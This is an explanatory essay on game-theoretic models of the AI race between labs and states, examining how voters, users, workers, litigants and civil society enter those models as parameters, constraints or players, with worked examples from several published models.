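# Publics, Workers and Civil Society in Models of the AI Race

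## Who counts as an actor in a model of AI development

A model of the AI race is a simplified, usually mathematical account of how rivals building artificial intelligence (AI) affect each other's decisions. The rivals are normally labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) or states, above all the United States and China. Researchers have published such models since the 2010s. In an early and much-cited model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams of developers trade safety for speed because the first to finish gains most. Officials and commentators use the same picture, without the mathematics, when they argue about who is winning.

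A model of the AI race that includes only labs and governments leaves out most of the world's population. These people vote, pay for subscriptions, strike, sue and attend planning meetings, and some of what they do affects the labs. Whether a modeller should include them is partly a technical question about what makes something an actor in a model and partly a political question about who ought to have a say over AI. Writers on the subject often conflate the two.

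### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each, which scores the possible results by how much that player likes them. Every player needs at least two strategies, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. If players move in turn, the modeller must also specify the order of moves and what each player knows when its turn comes.

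Two hypothetical labs can each develop their next model carefully or fast, and their payoffs are those of the encyclopedia's Prisoners' Dilemma. If both are careful, each gets 2. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast one gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. If both go fast, each gets 1. Going fast gives a lab a higher payoff whatever its rival does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

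If going fast lowers a lab's payoff by an amount *p*, because customers leave or a court fines it, then going fast yields 3 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a fast one. When *p* is greater than 1, care is the better choice in both cases, so the equilibrium shifts from both labs going fast to both being careful, even though they are as ambitious as before. Much of the argument over publics in models of AI development is about where *p* comes from and whether it stays the same.

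The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses two examples to illustrate the difference between parameters and players. To kick a rock down a hill, you need to know its weight and the slope, neither of which depends on your plans. A person you try to kick down the hill may see it coming and dodge, or kick first. In the second example, someone must choose between three bridges: a safe one, one with a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one with a 20% chance of a cobra bite. The safe bridge is the obvious choice until an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, trying to guess which bridge the fugitive will take. It may then no longer be safe, because the pursuer can work out that it is the obvious choice. The pursuer is a player, while the rocks and cobras are parameters, fixed numbers that nobody in the model chooses.

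### Five forms a public can take

A public can appear in a model in five forms, some of which fall between an inert object and a strategic actor. The forms differ in whether the public has options, whether it has aims, and whether it has foresight, meaning that it chooses based on what it expects the other actors to do.

| Form | Options? | Aims? | Foresight? | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
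| Absent | No | No | No | Nothing the public does enters the sums |
| Parameter | No | No | No | A number enters the sums, and nobody in the model can move it |
| Reaction function | Only in appearance | No | No | Behaviour varies with events, by a fixed rule |
| Constraint on a player | No | Yes | No | Some other player's list of options gets shorter |
| Player | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its choice depends on what it expects others to do |

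Suppose a lab wants to build a data centre, a warehouse of computers that draws a great deal of electricity and water, on the edge of a town. The full-size building would be worth 10 to the lab, and its best site elsewhere 6. (The numbers are invented.)

If the town is absent, the lab compares 10 with 6 and builds.

If the town is a parameter, the modeller sets the chance that it refuses and leaves the lab with nothing at, say, 30%. Building is then worth 7 on average, and the lab still goes ahead. If the chance were above 40%, the lab would go elsewhere.

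If the town is modelled as a reaction function, it becomes more likely to refuse the data centre as the centre's water use rises. If the full-size design is worth 10 to the lab and has a 50% chance of refusal, while a smaller design is worth 8 and has a 20% chance, the lab gets an average of 5 from the larger design and 6.4 from the smaller one, so it builds the smaller one. The town has changed the design without making a decision, and because its rule is fixed, a lab that learns the rule can work around it.

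In the constraint version, the lab bargains with a county executive who wants the tax revenue but would lose her next election if she signed for the full-size building. She rules out that design and signs for the smaller one, and the lab gets its 8. The residents' wishes affect the outcome only through her, and the residents make no move themselves.

In the final version, the town council is a player. It knows that the lab's outside option, what the lab gets if it makes no deal, is worth 6. So it can ask for a payment of almost 4 in return for the full-size building without the lab walking away. The lab can anticipate this, and might open talks with a second town or buy the land under another company's name before the council has heard about any data centre. Neither move makes sense in the other four versions, where nobody in the town is looking ahead.

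Even this last version simplifies, because it treats the town as a unitary actor with one set of aims, as modellers routinely treat states. A town contains a council, residents who hate the noise and a farmer who would love to sell.

Real cases are often hard to classify. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, reports in *Artificial Power* (2025) that local activism led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. A pause alone is consistent with modelling the activists as a parameter, a reaction function, a constraint or a player. Choosing between these would require knowing whether the activists timed their campaign to what the developers were about to do, and whether developers now choose sites with such campaigns in mind.

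A model can also include people who may be harmed but make no choices. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between developers who choose SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer needs *W* rounds to finish. An UNSAFE developer is *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Everyone else appears only as social welfare, which the race may harm, so by the test above they are not actors in the model.

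### What each group can withhold

Writers use "the public" loosely. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a sceptical forum post, defines it as average voters, while others use it for customers, protesters or everybody. The term is more useful if it means everyone whom AI affects, organised or not. A public in that sense can't withhold anything, because it has no way of deciding to. It does have opinions, but they are less reliable than a model parameter should be. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found strong support for regulation and a general preference for public authority over self-regulation by companies, whereas *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites polling in which people preferred that the companies do the regulating. According to the 2026 survey, preferences will probably also shift as people come into contact with AI, so the labs' own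 products influence public opinion.

Narrower groups have something to refuse.

Voters can withhold votes, though from politicians and not from labs, so their pressure arrives second-hand and mostly around elections.

Users can stop buying a company's products. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving a bad product or institution "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". He noticed that the two interfere with each other, because when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first and take their complaints with them. In an AI race, a customer who drops one lab for its rival changes who is ahead but may not slow the field. Many of the people on whom companies and agencies use AI aren't customers at all, such as job applicants screened out by software they never chose. The AI Now Institute describes AI as "used on us,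 not by us", often with no chance to opt out or seek remedy. People in this position can't leave, so they can only press for change through voice.

Workers can withhold labour. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that the researchers and engineers who build AI are geopolitical actors in their own right, with bargaining power because their skills are scarce and in high demand. Her main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme from which Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees. She concedes that such resistance seems to have weakened since. She deliberately leaves out the low-paid workers who label data, whose position is quite different because they are much easier to replace. Workers whose jobs AI may take over are a third case, because their labour is valuable to their own employers, who are the labs' customers.

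Litigants can withhold legal permission, for instance to copy a book or process personal data. They need a lawyer and a claim that a court will hear, but not majority support. One successful plaintiff can cost a lab more than a million worried poll respondents can. Landowners, towns and utilities can withhold land and power.

Organised civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups, churches) mostly works by getting other people to withhold things. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) credits it with making harms visible, representing affected communities and challenging misuse, but says it needs money, access to information and some official channel to do any of this. Such groups are also distinct from the public itself. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, asked whether the groups involved in AI governance represent the public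 or only subsections of it, and who funds them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) reflects this concern by treating "People" as one of four societal actors and aligning each non-governmental organisation with whichever actor its funding and accountability tie it to.

### Experts as advisers, auditors and authors

Experts also take part as advisers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul set up a body that, according to Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question* (2026), brings together leaders from technology, labour, finance, health care and civil society. A seat on such a body gives a group a hearing but no power to refuse anything. Such seats aren't typical, either. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found a lack of diverse stakeholders and a tendency to frame risks in narrow technical terms.

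Auditors change what the players know. In the two-lab game, a fast lab faces the penalty *p* only if somebody finds out. If auditors catch fast work half the time, the expected penalty is *p*/2, and *p* has to exceed 2 before careful work is the better choice. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists audits among the policy levers that modellers should study.

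The third role, author of the model, gets less attention but may matter most, because the author chooses the actors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes from a game in which participants act out an AI race that good outcomes almost always need coordination between actors with strong incentives to compete, whether companies or nations. It mentions social stability as something those actors should consider. One of the game's makers told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), that he would like to bring it to officials in Washington. If he succeeds, the officials will practise with a set of actors that he and his colleagues chose. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already examined the risks of race rhetoric, and the essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI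 Arms Race* (2026) warn that the framing can become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices that politicians consider.

### The critique

Put as an argument, the complaint against the models goes like this:

1. Models of AI development give choices to labs and states and to nobody else.
2. Voters, users, workers, litigants and organised groups change what labs do.
3. A model that omits parties who change the players' behaviour will get that behaviour wrong.
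4. So the models mislead anyone who uses them to predict the race or to choose policies for it.

Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has four kinds of player, including users and a "commentariat" of journalists and opinion leaders. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) has users, AI creators and regulators, but by its own account does not fully capture the race between companies. The premise holds much better if restricted to race models.

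Premise 2 is a matter of fact, and the evidence differs a lot from group to group.

Premise 3 needs the most scrutiny. Every model omits nearly everything, and an omission does harm only if it changes the result. If the public's whole effect is a constant *p*, a modeller can treat *p* as a parameter and lose nothing. The premise requires *p* to change in response to what the labs do, or because someone outside the labs is planning ahead. Shifting public preferences would meet the first condition. The second condition, which would justify treating someone outside the labs as a player, is harder to show.

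Some critics make only the descriptive claim that the models predict badly. Han and colleagues make it from inside the field, and Han co-wrote *To regulate or not*. They write that existing models are incomplete because they "neglect the social context surrounding AI development." They want to know when users' trust slows a race and how public scandals alter developers' incentives. In the Bennett School's collection, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman observes that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need can.

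The democratic claim is that people ought to have a say in AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) holds that everyone affected by AI is entitled to shape and govern it, through means such as local AI councils and public audits. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* calls for workers to have a "decisive say" in whether and how employers deploy AI. Forum writers tend to be blunter. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that including people in theory is not enough, and that campaigners should go to town halls, unions and churches.

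AI Now's best-known version combines the factual and political objections. *Artificial Power* argues that prophets of doom and of utopia both treat society as the object of an inevitable change, so that "we are all passive witnesses" to the technology's advance. This argument is about public debate, but the description also fits a formal race model rather well. AI Now considers it a factual error to call the public passive, because organised people have stopped things, and a political error, because people who believe they are passive won't organise.

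Whether the public affects AI development is a separate question from whether it should have a say. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, takes the public's effect on AI policy seriously and fears it. Conversely, if the public were powerless, models that include only labs and states would predict very well, and the democratic complaint would be at its most serious. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* comes close to this position. It argues that decisions binding everyone must include everyone, and that as AI rules stalled or were weakened in London, Brussels and Washington, one side turned up organised at every stage, and so far it hasn't been the public. This is a forceful argument for including the public, but it counts against the claim that the public affects AI development.

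## How race models work and where the public drops out

In most race models, anyone who isn't a rival can affect the result only through numbers that the modeller fixed in advance. Looking for the public in such a model therefore means asking who helps determine each of those numbers in the real world.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. When µ is large, differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

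The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are all in the same position, suppose they all choose the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

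- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning gives it *s* on average, and a rival's win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The gain from the cut is ε*se*/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε. The cost of the cut is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

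With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each choose 0.2, and it ends in disaster 80% of the time. Teams cut safety further when they have more rivals because the cut is less likely to hurt them. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it will probably never build the riskier AI, but it still gains as much from cutting safety.

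Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones, and the most capable team still wins. If every team knows every capability, the leader can take precautions and still win when it is far ahead, but not when the second team is close. With two teams and µ = *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% in both of these versions. Adding teams usually increases the danger here too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. A larger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

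Only the teams gain or lose anything in this model. A disaster scores 0 for each team, and the people it would ruin have no score. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and merging, are mostly for the teams to carry out. The public could affect the model only through *e*, the level of enmity between teams. For example, voters who hate a rival country could increase their government's enmity. But *e* is a constant, so nothing that happens during the race can change it.

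### A penalty for the team that causes the disaster

It is easy to add a response from the outside world to the model. Suppose that a penalty *k* falls only on the team responsible for a disaster. This extension and the results that follow are not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

A team whose own AI causes a disaster now gets −*k* instead of 0. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*k* on average, a rival's win is still worth *s*(1 − *e*), and the difference between them is *s*(*e* + *k*) − *k*. Each unit of safety that the team gives up costs it 1 + *k* if it wins, because a disaster both destroys the prize and brings the penalty. Setting the gain from a small cut equal to its cost gives

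[*s*(*e* + *k*) − *k*]/µ = (1 + *k*)/*n*,

and therefore

*s* = [µ(1 + *k*)/*n* + *k*]/(*e* + *k*), with 1 as the ceiling.

When *k* = 0 this is the original formula. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety levels are:

| Penalty *k* | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty worth half the prize makes five teams slightly more careful than two teams would be with no penalty. It also raises the average payoff of each of the five teams from 0.04 to 0.06, because it restrains their rivals too. Each team would do even better if it alone were exempt. A lab could therefore sincerely want strict liability for the whole industry while lobbying for its own exemption.

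The penalty *k* can include damages, boycotts and voter anger, but it is a parameter, so the public is still not a player in the game. For *k* to be a player's choice, someone outside the teams, such as a legislature, would have to set it while anticipating how the teams will respond. A legislature might want safe AI but also tax revenue, and it might worry that a strict law would drive labs abroad. It might also threaten a penalty of 0.5 but, after a disaster, pardon the guilty lab because half the country's hospitals run on its software. Labs that foresee the pardon will act as if *k* were low. A modeller who fixes *k* at 0.5 assumes that the legislature will set and enforce that penalty despite these pressures.

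Extinction also rules out any later penalty, since nobody would be left to sue, vote or cancel a subscription, and no lab would be left to pay. If half of all possible disasters would cause extinction, a penalty of 0.5 is worth only 0.25 on average, and the safety level of five teams falls from 0.53 to 0.40. A penalty meant to prevent the worst disasters has to attach to something earlier, such as a launch without a safety certificate.

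### A race over many rounds

In *To regulate or not*, SAFE and UNSAFE developers race over a series of rounds. Here *s* is the UNSAFE developer's speed, where the SAFE developer's is 1. Each round brings a small benefit *b*, and the first to finish takes a large prize *B*. An UNSAFE developer has probability *p*<sub>r</sub> of a setback that can wipe out its gains. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

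The developers in this game copy whichever strategies earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium. The question is which of three strategies spreads: always SAFE, always UNSAFE, or a conditional strategy that starts SAFE and then repeats the rival's last move.

When the race is short and the prize dwarfs the benefits along the way, developers do better if everyone is SAFE than if everyone is UNSAFE when *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) is below 1, but SAFE behaviour spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) is below 1. The first threshold reflects that if everyone is UNSAFE, prizes arrive *s* times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>. The second has an extra factor of 3 because of how SAFE and UNSAFE developers split the prize. A SAFE developer gets half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer gets the whole prize against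 a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, which is three times as much in total before accounting for speed and setbacks.

If *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are setback risks of about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, they are all better off choosing speed. Between the two, developers face a dilemma in which all would be better off SAFE but all drift to UNSAFE. *To regulate or not* finds a need for regulation only in this range.

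The part of this game that could best represent the public is the chance that an UNSAFE developer is caught. The paper calls this a simple form of regulation, but it could also represent a newspaper exposé or a month of cancelled subscriptions. This chance does not appear in either threshold for the short race. In the paper's example of a short race, the benefit is 4 per round and the prize is 10,000. An UNSAFE developer needs about 67 rounds to win, so even if it were caught in every round, it would lose less than 300. Detection matters in the long race, which lasts a million rounds in the paper's example. There, a high enough chance of being caught makes UNSAFE developers rare. If this is right, customers and regulators who can only reduce a lab's current income have little influence over a lab that believes the finish is near. They would have to threaten the prize itself, for instance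 with a law against selling whatever the winner builds.

The game's "social welfare" also leaves out the public, because it is the developers' average payoff. Even in the version where setbacks spread, they spread only to other developers in the race. This definition affects the warning in *To regulate or not* that regulation below the 33% threshold could reduce welfare. If each setback also harmed bystanders by as much as the prize is worth, the same arithmetic would halve the threshold to about 17%, and some of the risk-taking that the paper would encourage would be harmful overall.

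### People and language models as players

The developers in all these models are interchangeable. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 340 people with seven language models in a two-company version of the game. The data on people came from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Each round, a company moves 1 step (Safe) or 1.5 steps (Unsafe). After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front wins 100 but may then lose everything, and the risk is higher the more often it played Unsafe. This version leaves out the chance of being found out, the only number that might have reflected the public's influence.

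People played Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, while the language models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). People also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games showed only two.

The evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time at medium risk and about 2% at high risk, but the experiment with human volunteers found no clear difference between the two. The opponent's previous move predicted people's choices better than the risk level did. Volunteers aren't AI company executives, but the predicted gap is large enough that failing to find it should lower confidence in exact thresholds.

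An obvious way to add the missing voters and customers is to have language models play them. Pham and colleagues tested companies rather than publics, and they call their findings exploratory, but the findings suggest that a simulated electorate made of copies of one model might well have too few kinds of voter. It might also fail to follow the game. One small model they audited recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

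### Races between two states

More recent models often replace the developers with two governments, in effect the United States and China. In a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, the two governments face a Prisoners' Dilemma, but mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of being first.

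Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion. The first state to deploy advanced AI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the slower state gets a share *S*. If the AI is unsafe, both states lose *D*. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state rushes when leading is better for it than following. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. If *S* = 0, π = 0.5 and *I* = 1, a state will deploy as soon as *V* passes 2, whether *D* is 10 or 10,000. But if *D* is 10, deploying is worth it on average only when *V* passes 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where both states race towards an expected loss. A larger *D* widens this region but doesn't slow either state down.

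The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway, with a system that is just as likely to fail. If there were a real chance that both would wait, *D* would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, while RAND's describes the choice before it starts. I think Tan concedes a good deal here, because much of the argument over AI policy is about whether the other side would hold back.

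As a remedy, Tan supposes a regulator that makes the leader deposit money before it deploys. The leader forfeits the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, because a liability that fell due after extinction would leave "no one alive to pay out". The right deposit in his model is 2*D*, because his "social planner", who stands for society's interests, adds up the losses of the two players. Even if each state's *D* covers all its own citizens, that sum leaves out everyone in the rest of the world. If their losses come to *R*, the deposit should be 2*D* + *R*, though Tan accepts that even 2*D* is more than anyone could post. The regulator has no aims and makes no choices in the model, though it would somehow have to collect from two sovereign states.

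His second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, no value of *V* makes rushing worthwhile. He borrows this idea from the "windfall clause", a proposal whose original title referred to distributing AI's benefits "for the common good", but in the two-player version the money goes to the other racer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. Their two states choose whether to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. Take two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything (*W* = 1) and little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). Their formulas then give three cases:

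- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, a fourth case can also arise, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The public has no move in this model, but Roussel and colleagues cite polls as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. In one, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But these polls measure the public's fears, while *C* represents a state's. Public fears influence the state through parties, elections and lobbying, which the paper lists among its omissions under the heading "nested games", with the four-year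 presidential cycle as an example.

The omission affects the paper's own case. The paper counts President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a sign that governments were taking the danger more seriously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the kind of election that the model leaves out. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

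### Elections by dice roll

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, comes closest of the race models to giving voters a part. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team picks up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and the facilitator decides what happens.

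A US election takes place every second turn. The facilitator decides the result by rolling a die and considering factors such as the economy, foreign interference and unrest over unemployment. The electorate is therefore modelled as a reaction to conditions, plus some luck. The facilitator can represent Congress and the courts in the same way, for example by requiring an extra roll for congressional opposition or a legal challenge if the US team tries to nationalise a company.

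The facilitators report that elections disrupted American strategy. US teams sometimes spent all their actions on winning the next election. A change of party, particularly from Democrat to Republican, often destroyed trust and agreements with other states, while players tended to portray China as steadier. AI determined the outcome of a presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

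This is weak evidence about real elections. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups of players included people who worked on AI or were training to, and even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Elections were also bound to cause some disruption, because the rules scheduled one every second turn and let a die help settle it. The game does show how an election looks from inside a government team, which cannot tell voters rejecting its plan because they dislike it from bad luck.

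One result from the early, free-form games counts against the critics of race models. When the designers added other teams, those with no advanced AI research and no power to govern it had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome. This is the closest these studies come to directly testing the effect of adding outsiders. But how much a team can do depends on the rules and the facilitator. A team of trade unionists, for example, won't achieve much if the rules don't allow strikes. The facilitators themselves think a larger game with many more actors would be worth running. They also report that in almost every game they explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety's sake. No team ever took it, and none of the four teams represented the people who might have objected.

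Some modellers give users and journalists choices of their own, but the models above represent everyone outside the labs and governments as a number or a random event, if at all.

| Model | Players | What they choose | Where the public is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of development teams | A safety level | Perhaps behind enmity, *e*; otherwise absent |
| The same model with a penalty | Any number of development teams | A safety level | In the penalty, *k* |
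| *To regulate or not* | Developers who copy successful rivals | SAFE or UNSAFE | In the chance of being found out |
| Pham and colleagues | Two to five companies, played by people or language models | Safe or Unsafe, each round | Absent |
| RAND's 2025 model | Two states | Restraint or racing | Inside each state, which has a single set of aims |
| Tan | Two states | Whether to deploy first | In the shared loss, *D*, and behind a regulator that makes no choices |
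| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause | Behind the cost of catastrophe, *C*, with polls as evidence |
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | Policy actions and research effort | In the dice rolls for elections, Congress and the courts |

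## Bargaining between states, and the need for consent at home

In a bargaining model, rivals can agree to stop racing or to race less dangerously. Each compares the deal with its outside option, usually continuing to race, and signs only if the deal is better. Writers on AI have proposed bargains over access to a rival's technology, shares of the eventual profits, limits on the size of training runs, and safety from sabotage.

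The parties in these models are nearly always states or companies, each with a single set of aims. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a race between two major states or blocs, and looks for the type of agreement that would give the first defector the smallest advantage. The treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rests on a coalition that the United States and China would lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors with measurable beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. It argues that governments willing to negotiate would take the risks seriously, and cites a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures in the United States and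 China. The statement is evidence of what experts believe, but much weaker evidence of what the legislators who might have to approve an agreement believe.

### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between two states, one of which is ahead. The paper is a preliminary draft on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

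In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and each new one by the leading state may be "transformative AI". Transformative AI ends the race, with a large prize for the winner and a loss for the other state. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to get there.

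Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the arrangement even once, both resume racing permanently. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

The threat of a resumed race holds the deal together. The laggard has to be close enough for the leader to fear it, but far enough behind to prefer the deal to racing. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little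 to fear from losing.

Money can be a worse inducement than technology. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap would widen as the leader continued its research alone. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to pose a threat, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal, although payments do work for some parameter values in the model.

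In the model, nobody has to ratify the deal, even though the leader's government would repeatedly give technology to its main rival. In the numerical example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. If the leader's legislature blocked one transfer in twenty, an assumption that is not in the draft, the deal would collapse before anyone reached transformative AI about 31% of the time, although both governments wanted to keep it.

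The draft's historical case shows how the need for consent can change a deal. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without the bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. Because the superpowers needed these states to join, the version that the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology.

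*The IAEA Solution* starts from the worry that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks, but its model measures only how well the two racers do. Stafford and Trager acknowledge this limit, writing that humanity might be better off with a total ban on the most dangerous technologies, while a deal that slows progress on others might harm third parties. They would also like models to include non-governmental organisations. Such a group can't credibly threaten to race recklessly itself, but it might offer to help whichever racer is safest, giving all of them a reason to be careful.

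### Pledging the winnings

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. The players are companies, and their outside option is to race without the clause. The clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company loses anything by signing first.

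The donation makes companies more careful because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. If a company knows that it leads by Δ, and the enmity between companies is *e*, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A clause multiplies the enmity by

(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*),

where *t* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away and *d* is how much the companies dislike the causes. At *d* = 0 a donation is as good to them as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

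Take two companies with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. The leader's average payoff is 0.3 and the follower's is 0. If both instead pledge three quarters of the prize to causes they mildly dislike (*d* = 0.2), the leader chooses full safety, its payoff rises to 0.85, and the follower's rises to 0.6.

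The public benefits from the donations but doesn't choose the causes or vote on the clause. Giving the public a say could prevent the deal. If a legislature insisted on spending the money in ways the companies strongly disliked (*d* = 0.8), the same pledge would raise safety only to 0.48 and cut the leader's payoff to 0.19. The leader would then do better to refuse a pledge of any size.

Enforcement is a harder problem. A company that wins a race to transformative AI may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. Bova and colleagues reply that companies would gain so much from a working clause that they have a powerful incentive to make their promises credible. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they knew who was ahead. But both points concern companies that haven't yet won. A winner has already benefited from its rivals' caution, and keeping the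 promise would only cost it money. The model also treats each company as a single actor, so shareholders can't object and employees can't bargain with it over the terms.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe an unspoken bargain between states in which none tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence and none attacks. A state that does try should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and tampering, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

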